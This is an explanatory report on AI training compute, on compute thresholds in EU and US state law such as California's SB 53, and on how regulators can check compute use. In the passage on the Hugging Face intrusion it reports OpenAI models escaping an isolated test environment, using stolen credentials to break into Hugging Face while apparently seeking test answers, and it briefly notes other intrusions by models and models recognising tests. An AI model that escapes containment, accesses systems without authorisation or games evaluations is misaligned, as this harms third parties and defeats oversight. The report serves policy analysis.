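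### The falling cost of a fixed level of performance

The price of reaching any particular level of performance has fallen quickly because chips do more work per dollar and better methods need fewer operations. The second kind of gain is called algorithmic efficiency. An early study of it, OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found that by 2019 it took 44 times less compute to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. The gain is faster for language models, at the threefold a year that Epoch AI uses to estimate the longest useful run.

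*Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, a LessWrong post from early 2024, asks what it would then have taken OpenAI to train a model as good as GPT-3. The post multiplies together the gains from several improvements:

- A better design and training recipe reduced the compute needed by somewhere between 1.25 and 6 times. The upper figure comes from experiments on small models, and the gain may shrink at larger sizes.
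- Mixture-of-experts designs saved another factor of about 2.5.
- A better balance between parameters and text saved a factor of about 3. DeepMind showed in 2022 that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 610 billion tokens should slightly outperform GPT-3, with 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.
- OpenAI's unpublished improvements saved between 1.5 and 13 times.

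The central estimate is that matching GPT-3's performance took 170 times fewer FLOP in 2024 than in 2020. Epoch AI's figure at the time, about 2.3-fold a year, would give a 28-fold reduction over the same four years, and threefold a year would give 81-fold. The last item on the list is a guess about work that OpenAI has kept secret, and leaving it out would lower the estimate to roughly 40-fold. A commenter on the post argued that better design alone, without mixture-of-experts, gave only about a sixfold gain, and that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from developers' willingness to use more text and more compute.

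The table prices GPT-3's level of performance at the October 2026 rental rate for an H100, at 35 per cent utilisation.

| Method | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2020 recipe | 3.14 × 10^23 | 252,000 | $690,000 |
| Smaller model, more text | 1.1 × 10^23 | 88,000 | $240,000 |
| The 170-fold estimate | 1.8 × 10^21 | 1,500 | $4,000 |

Faster chips alone have cut the cost from millions of dollars to less than one million. The first two rows use well-tested methods, but the last is a calculation that nobody checked by training such a model.

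Andrej Karpathy has done that check for GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. In January 2026, according to a note that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy trained a model with the same average score across 22 tests for about $73, in about three hours on eight H100s. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, through both cheaper hardware and better methods. Epoch AI's estimates for the two combined would give a faster fall of fourfold a year.

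### How long it took others to match GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. About seven months later, DeepMind had finished Gopher, a larger model that performed better. DeepMind was already working on large language models and had the chips to train them. Everyone else took longer. Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 directly, in May 2022. That summer, a collaboration led by the company Hugging Face released BLOOM, and French public research agencies paid for more than $3 million of the computing. Tsinghua University and Zhipu, the company now called Z.ai, released GLM-130B in August.

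By September 2022 there were about a dozen models of this class. Nearly all came from large companies or from partnerships that included a well-funded one, and no university or independent group seems to have produced one alone. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, set out to copy GPT-3 but stopped at 20 billion parameters, using about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a third of GPT-3's total. OpenAI had described its model in detail and Nvidia had released software for splitting a model across many GPUs, so the methods were largely public and the main obstacle was the cost of the chips.

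That obstacle has since shrunk. Apertus-70B, a publicly funded Swiss research model, took about 20 times as much compute in 2025 as OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Volunteers who trained Covenant-72B over the open internet probably also used more compute than GPT-3 took.

GPT-4's level of performance spread at a similar speed. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, using an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. In December 2024, 28 months later, DeepSeek-V3 did better on most standard tests with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth as much. The compute needed to reach GPT-4's level therefore fell about 2.2-fold a year, and the true rate is higher because V3 was the better model.

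### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Developers who follow the leaders can also train on the output of the leaders' models, which is called distillation. They send a strong model many prompts, record the answers and fine-tune their own model to produce similar ones. The strong model's developer has already paid for the experiments and the reinforcement learning that made those answers good.

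Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot did. If each exchange held 2,000 tokens, the collection would contain about 26 billion tokens, less than a five-hundredth of the text on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. Training on it would add very little to the total compute.

Denain and Wu asked whether companies can skip experiments by learning from the leaders. If they can, followers should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but with only three companies and wide margins of error, the comparison is inconclusive. Z.ai's model GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, which is weak evidence that Z.ai used distillation, but the model could also have picked up the name from the large amount of Claude-written text now on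 the web.

A developer that distills a stronger model still needs a capable base model, so it must pretrain one or build on somebody else's. It can copy only what appears in the stronger model's answers, so it lags by at least the time it takes to collect them. The leading developers can also try to detect and block accounts that collect answers in bulk.

### Why the frontier stays expensive while older levels spread

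The figures above give a rough forecast of what it will cost to match the model from the $219 million run of 10^26 FLOP. If that cost falls 2.5-fold a year, as it did for GPT-2, it will be about $35 million after two years and $5.6 million after four, the same as DeepSeek's figure for V3. If it falls fourfold a year, it will be under $1 million after four years. The slower rate is more plausible for now because rental prices rose in 2026.

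At the growth rate Cottier and colleagues measured, the largest runs would cost 33 times as much after the same four years. Better methods don't close this gap, because the leading companies can use them too, on far more chips. A company with $100 million a year to spend on compute can expect to reach the leaders' current level within a few years, but by then the difference between its spending and theirs will be larger than it is now.

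The forecast could be wrong in either direction. Capabilities would spread more slowly if developers published less or blocked distillation, or if governments kept chips scarce. They would spread faster if a leading developer released its model's parameters, because others could then skip pretraining, as Cursor did by building on Moonshot's model. Even at the slower rate, the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model every year, which complicates any law that sets a fixed FLOP threshold.

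## Setting a compute threshold in law

Several governments use training compute to decide which AI developers have extra legal duties. These duties begin at a compute threshold, and the main thresholds so far have been 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The table converts these thresholds into chip time and rental cost, assuming 35 per cent utilisation and the October 2026 price of $2.74 per H100-hour.

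| Threshold | Where it applies | H100-hours | Rental cost | A model above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU, general-purpose models | 80,000 | $220,000 | GPT-3 (3.1 × 10^23) |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU, models with systemic risk | 8 million | $22 million | GPT-4 (about 2.1 × 10^25) |
| 10^26 FLOP | California; US executive order, 2023 to 2025 | 80 million | $219 million | Grok 4 (about 5 × 10^26) |

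### The European Union's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Act doesn't say how large such a model has to be, so the European Commission gave a compute threshold in guidelines of July 2025. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

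The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning that it is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users. In Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, 33 models had reached 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 might have.

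The Act's introductory text counts pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data towards the total. By the usual formula, pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. The formula leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens and all post-training, and the model would be over the threshold if these added about 3 per cent.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning takes far less. Cursor says that its own training made up 85 per cent of the compute for Composer 2.5, nearly six times as much as the base model took, so that modification would exceed the threshold.

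### The American order of 2023

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to report their training plans, how they protected the models' parameters and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

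The order also covered any cluster in a single data centre with a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s. That is about 101,000 H100s, which could do 10^26 FLOP in about a month. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal law has replaced it.

### California's two tests

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, again set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, call it the first state law designed to address catastrophic risks from advanced AI. When they wrote, few models had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

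SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition doesn't mention compute used to generate synthetic data or run abandoned experiments. Operations count equally regardless of number format, so an 8-bit multiplication counts the same as a 16-bit one.

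A frontier developer is one that has trained a frontier model or started to, based on the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. A small company that fine-tunes another firm's frontier model therefore doesn't become a frontier developer. A frontier developer whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has further duties.

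| Duty under SB 53 | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Also summaries of risk assessments and outside evaluators' role |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes, with a review every year |
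| Send the state summaries of risks from using its own models internally | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large frontier developer that breaks the rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

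A committee later added a revenue test of $100 million to the compute test to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A later Assembly analysis shows that legislators then raised it to $500 million and dropped a part of the bill that covered models below the compute threshold. At 10^26 FLOP, the revenue test exempts few companies, because not many with less than $500 million in revenue can spend $219 million on one training run. It would exempt many more if the compute threshold were lower.

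### New York and Illinois

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. The bill originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that September that the bill also covered models derived from them. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version closer to California's law, with the same $500 million revenue threshold but only 72 hours to report an incident.

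Illinois followed in 2026 with Senate Bill 315, which was the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California's legislators had removed a similar requirement from SB 53.

### Why lawmakers use compute

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, and the criteria for that review summarize well what lawmakers want from a threshold. As the department lists them, they include how simple it is for a company to tell whether the law covers it, whether it can tell before training begins, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

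Compute has two advantages as a legal threshold. Developers can estimate it before training by multiplying six by the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, whereas nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Outsiders can also estimate it, although Epoch AI's 22 uncertain models show that these estimates are imprecise. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be hard to hide because it would take roughly 100,000 H100s for a month.

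A high threshold also spares small developers. The legislature said it wanted SB 53 to follow the frontier of AI research "while avoiding burdening smaller companies". A company that can't afford 80 million H100-hours can ignore the law. A threshold based on test scores wouldn't give small developers that certainty, because a cheap model might score well.

A compute threshold makes sense only if compute is a reasonable stand-in for how dangerous a model could be. Newsom rejected that assumption in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53. He argued that a law focused on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A year later he signed SB 53, which also focuses on the largest models but imposes lighter duties.

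### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Epoch AI estimates that better methods triple what a given amount of compute can achieve each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 would take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later, and less than 10^25 after a little over two years. A newly trained model of the same capability would fall under California's law at first, then under only the EU's systemic-risk rules, and finally under neither.

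Developers have already released better models that took less compute to train. According to an Epoch AI estimate reported by Transformer, GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, though continuing the growth of earlier GPT models would have required about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining.

The largest training runs keep growing, so more models cross a fixed threshold every year, including some that are unremarkable by then. The threshold can cover these ordinary models while missing capable new ones, and setting it at a different number cannot correct both errors.

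The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold through secondary legislation, without a new Act. California's procedure is weaker because the technology department only makes yearly recommendations, which the legislature can ignore. The first are due by 1 January 2027. The bill originally let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but legislators replaced that power with the recommendations.

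A law could also set the threshold at a fraction of the largest run so far. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold of one tenth would be about 5 × 10^25. This would stop the number of covered models from growing without limit, but as the largest runs grew, the threshold would rise while the compute needed for any particular dangerous skill fell. Regulators would also have to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret.

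A test based on money has a similar effect. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have covered some fine-tuned models only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million at cloud prices, adjusted for inflation. As chips get cheaper, $10 million buys more operations, which protects small developers but also lets steadily more capable models go uncovered.

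### Capability that doesn't come from pretraining

Post-training can improve a model greatly while adding few operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published figures on this on 4 December 2026, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported them in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The table compares four OpenAI models by pretraining loss (lower is better) and by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into one score.

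| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, so nearly all of their gain came after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than any of them and still scored below o1. Counting reinforcement learning compute toward a threshold, as SB 53 does, wouldn't have helped much. The reasoning training typical of 2025 took at most about 5 per cent as much compute as GPT-4, which would rarely move a model across a threshold.

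The pattern isn't limited to OpenAI. Capability scores grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The rule is still worth having, because developers have since greatly increased post-training. If Cursor's 85 per cent became normal, a threshold on pretraining alone would miss most of the training compute.

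A training threshold also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer. Reasoning models do better with longer chains of intermediate steps, and users can run many copies at once, so the same amount of training compute can lead to quite different abilities. Developers can't calculate these abilities in advance because they depend on how people use the model. The practical response is to supplement the threshold with a capability test that gives the model as much compute as a determined user could afford.

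Distilling a stronger model needs even less compute. New York's original bill tried to address this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. That reaches only deliberate, large-scale copying. It would also be hard to enforce against a company that denied using another model's answers, because so much AI-written text is now on the web.

### Anthropic's disclosure

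The same post by Kaplan has the most important evidence so far on whether 10^26 FLOP still marks the frontier. According to the passage backslashN quotes, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than that, and many used "considerably less". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. It therefore counts nearly the same compute as SB 53 does, so most of the year's Claude models probably weren't frontier models under California law.

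McCandlish said that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute use, IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms and thinks progress could speed up further as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't get much bigger. McCandlish still considers compute an important input, but wants regulation to take account of what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

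Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that methods developed later would cut the compute for a model of the same quality to about 10^26. If that is right, SB 53 covered Anthropic's strongest models in 2026 but might not cover an equally strong one trained in 2027. Both numbers are one commenter's inferences from prices and loss curves, and Anthropic has not published compute totals for individual models.

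Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. A less efficient company's models would already be above 10^26, so the lower threshold would add few of them. McCandlish admits to having no access to other companies' training figures, so this belief is not based on measurement. The disclosure still put Anthropic at some disadvantage, since leading developers usually keep these figures from competitors.

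### Whether 10^25 would burden small developers

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold. In October he criticised a bill circulating in Congress that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, and said Anthropic had written it. He accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

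On 30 November, David Sacks argued that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. He argued that, at that level, rules with fixed costs would burden small companies most and favor large ones that can absorb them (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

Anthropic's figures, published four days later, weaken the comparison with 10^27. Sacks puts the frontier at up to 100 times the threshold, but most of the year's Claude models took no more than 10 times the threshold to train. Grok 4, the largest known run, took about 50 times the threshold.

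Whether his worry about cost is justified depends on which companies count as small. Renting the compute for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $22 million. Total research compute can cost 4.4 to 10 times as much as the final runs, so a developer making one such model might spend $100 million to $220 million on compute. Few startups spend that much today.

The stronger part of the objection is that the threshold would eventually cover startups. If the computing that a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year, the same run will cost about $12 million after two years and under $7 million after four. A revenue test would keep exempting startups however cheap compute became. SB 53's $500 million line would do this, and McCandlish's proposal is also for large developers. Such a test would answer much of Sacks's case against 10^25, but a small company might then build something dangerous without being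 subject to the rules.

Developers that offer their models in the EU already have to check their training compute against a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, so a matching American threshold would cover few companies that have never had to calculate theirs.

### Which rule left out the Hugging Face intrusion

Another reason McCandlish gave for lowering the threshold was that relying on 10^26 alone had left an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, outside the scope of regulation. KQED instead attributes the gap to the kinds of incident that developers must report.

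In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking other systems and confined them to an isolated environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the only service connecting that environment to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials. OpenAI concluded that they were looking for the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help.

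SB 53 requires a report only if an incident involves a frontier model and fits at least one of four descriptions, which the California Legislature defined as follows:

- someone gains access to the model's parameters, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury
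- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior"

The intrusion is not known to have injured anyone, and nothing public suggests damage near $1 billion, so only the law's description of deception could apply. The law excludes tests meant to provoke deception of the developer, but OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking. KQED's report that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation is therefore too broad. A regulator could still decide that exploiting a software flaw isn't deception, or that the incident didn't show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

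The harm requirement is therefore enough to explain why OpenAI didn't have to report, unless a regulator read the description of deception broadly. The compute threshold may also have exempted OpenAI. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. If neither took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, OpenAI would have had no duty to report, however much damage they did. OpenAI hasn't published the models' training compute, so outsiders can't tell. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said only that the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, which could mean either the harm requirement or the compute threshold.

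McCandlish and KQED could both be right about what the law excluded, but their accounts imply different changes to it. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would probably have brought the models under SB 53 without requiring a report. Removing the requirement for harm would have helped only if the models were above the threshold.

The incidents that came to light afterwards suggest that the harm requirement matters more than the compute threshold. Mission Local lists intrusions into outside companies' systems by models from Anthropic and Meta, and an earlier case in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 didn't cover those either, and the models involved were probably not all below 10^26 operations.

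In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by adding explicit duties to monitor models during training and evaluation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. In November the state's attorney general sued the company over the intrusion. The case relies on a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and a claim of public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and neither depends on how much compute a model took to train.

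### Testing capabilities as well

A law could instead apply to models with dangerous capabilities, whatever their training compute. SB 53 includes a version of this. Compute and revenue determine which companies must write a framework, and the framework must define the capabilities at which the company would consider a model a possible catastrophic risk. The weakness is that each company sets its own capability thresholds.

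OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers across the industry should compare models by how well they predict text before any post-training. This is measured as a loss, where lower is better. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's own test text, and the company's newest models are below 0.8. Unlike a FLOP count, the loss reflects better methods as well as more compute.

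Perplexity has a gap too, as Kaplan's figures for o1 and o3 show, because it doesn't measure post-training. Scores also depend on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens, which makes them hard to compare between companies, as the newsletter writer thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A developer also can't know the score before training.

Kaplan prefers to use several measures at once, including benchmarks of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors based inside the companies. Benchmarks would have flagged o3 before GPT-4.5, whereas a limit on pretraining compute would not. But capability tests are expensive and can miss things. The funder Open Philanthropy warned in a call for research proposals that evaluations were not on track for the role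 governments and companies expect them to play. Kaplan adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

For these reasons, compute thresholds and model tests work best in sequence. A compute threshold can identify, before training starts, which developers must test their models, and the results can then determine which safeguards each model needs. This makes a low threshold less of a burden, because a harmless model above it faces little beyond testing. The EU's rules are close to this approach, since a developer can use evidence about a model to rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

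The federal government acted without any threshold in June 2026. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the Commerce Department, citing national security, used its export-control powers to make Anthropic cut off access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Officials could respond to a particular model's abilities, whatever its training compute, but developers could not calculate in advance whether their models would face the same treatment. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars who consider this kind of regulation less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute.

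### California's proposed limit on automated research

In November 2026 California published recommendations for its next AI law in a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). They would also have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one (Wiblin, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*), which would close the gap that KQED identified.

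The report also proposes a new rule under which companies would tell the state every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share. Because the rule would apply to a company's whole fleet, it would cover experiments and trial runs, which thresholds on individual models leave out. Experiments and trial runs took 82 per cent of the GPU-hours that Ai2 counted for Olmo 3.

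None of this is law yet, and legislators return on 7 December. By default, a law passed next year would take effect in January 2028, but a two-thirds majority in both houses could bring it into force at once. Wiblin, who supports the plan, warns that the law would need a definition of AI research that companies can't escape by relabelling their work. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, welcomed the report but did not mention the cap among the parts he supported.

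## Checking how much compute a developer has used

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its new model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, just under California's threshold of 10^26. The regulator has to check that figure, and also that the developer has not trained a larger model without declaring it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems. For a declared run, the regulator checks whether it happened as described. To rule out undeclared runs, it has to account for every large group of chips, including any it has not found. A government checking a treaty partner faces the same two problems, usually with less cooperation.

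### The developer's own records

The configuration file for a training run lists the model's layers, width and experts, the training log gives the loss and the number of tokens at each step, and the cluster's scheduling software records which chips ran the job and for how long. An auditor with access to all three can calculate total compute from the model's design and token count, calculate it again from chip time, and check whether the results agree.

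Most of the remaining error comes from differences in how operations are counted. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used between 3.3 and 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, depending on how much of attention one counts. The higher figure is about a quarter larger, and a similar increase would bring the developer's 8 × 10^25 to 10^26. A law therefore has to specify which operations count before an audit can settle a close case.

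The auditor also needs to know that the records belong to the model in question. One check is to restart training from a saved checkpoint, repeat a short stretch and compare the result with the next saved checkpoint. The two will not match exactly, because training is not perfectly reproducible.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing outside auditors inside AI companies to check how they divide their compute. In one version, a company would have to spend at least 70 per cent of its compute on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research. The company would publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so the auditors would not have to judge which research counts as safety. But a developer could leave a cluster out of its internal records, so the auditors also need a list of its chips from another source.

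### Why compute leaves evidence outside the company

Outsiders can gather such evidence because computing takes place on physical machines. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms:

- It is detectable, because large runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.
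- It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their speeds.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC depends on.

The claim that compute can be quantified is strongest for hardware. Sastry and colleagues distinguish a cluster's speed from the amount of compute that went into a particular model, and note that measures of that amount are not yet fully standardised.

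### Cloud providers' records

Many developers rent their chips, so their suppliers know how much compute they used. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of large customers and report heavy use to regulators. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, included an identity rule for foreign customers. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), the House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for some remote use of American chips.

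A provider can count chip-hours accurately because it bills for them. Its estimate of FLOP is less accurate because it may not know the utilisation. At 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, 80 million H100-hours correspond to between 0.9 and 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes California's threshold. The bill also doesn't separate training from answering users' requests.

OpenAI and Anthropic each rent chips from several companies, so a regulator would have to combine their suppliers' records. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies that own large numbers of chips, so there may be no outside supplier to ask. Sastry and colleagues warn that a database of such records would also attract spies, because it would show who was training what and at what scale.

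### Chip sales, ownership and location

Sales records cover companies that own their chips as well as those that rent. Sastry and colleagues describe an international registry in which chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. No such registry exists, but Epoch AI has estimated ownership from public information. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

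Ownership doesn't show where a chip is or who is using it. Congress may soon require checks on where chips are. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to this year's defence bill, which has not yet passed. The act would allow checks by inspection, company statements or signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, though they put nothing in writing.

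The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia has built optional software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ordinary internet delays make the estimate rough, but it can be good enough to tell one region of the world from another.

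### Power and satellite images

Large data centres are visible from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes them from warehouses and factories by the combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Free satellite images show when builders clear the land, and sharper commercial ones show the number of fans on each cooling unit. Epoch AI also uses building and air-quality permits, company statements and sometimes thermal images from drones.

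Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (90 per cent interval: 30 to 79 per cent). Coverage is weakest for sites below 100 megawatts, which are numerous enough for their combined capacity to be significant. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. That many chips could perform 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation, more than the EU's systemic-risk threshold but less than California's.

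These figures show only what outsiders can find. Governments have better images and can demand sales records. Epoch AI's method is public, so outsiders can check it. SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images but sells its model privately, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

### From megawatts to FLOP

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, illustrates the estimate. One of its buildings has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. According to a permit, the system handles 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

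Cooling also has to remove heat from lights and power supplies, so the computing equipment draws somewhat less than this:

power of computing equipment = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead for a Google site should be between 1 and 1.2, which gives 175 to 210 megawatts for this building. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 237 megawatts for the whole site.

The next step converts power into chips:

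number of chips = power of computing equipment ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts. Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, which makes 1.45 kilowatts per chip, so 237 megawatts would run about 163,000 H100s. Omaha uses several generations of Google's own chips, which Epoch AI infers from the company's chip holdings at the time each part of the site opened. It estimates their combined speed at 199,000 H100-equivalents. If these chips, like the H100, run half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation would give:

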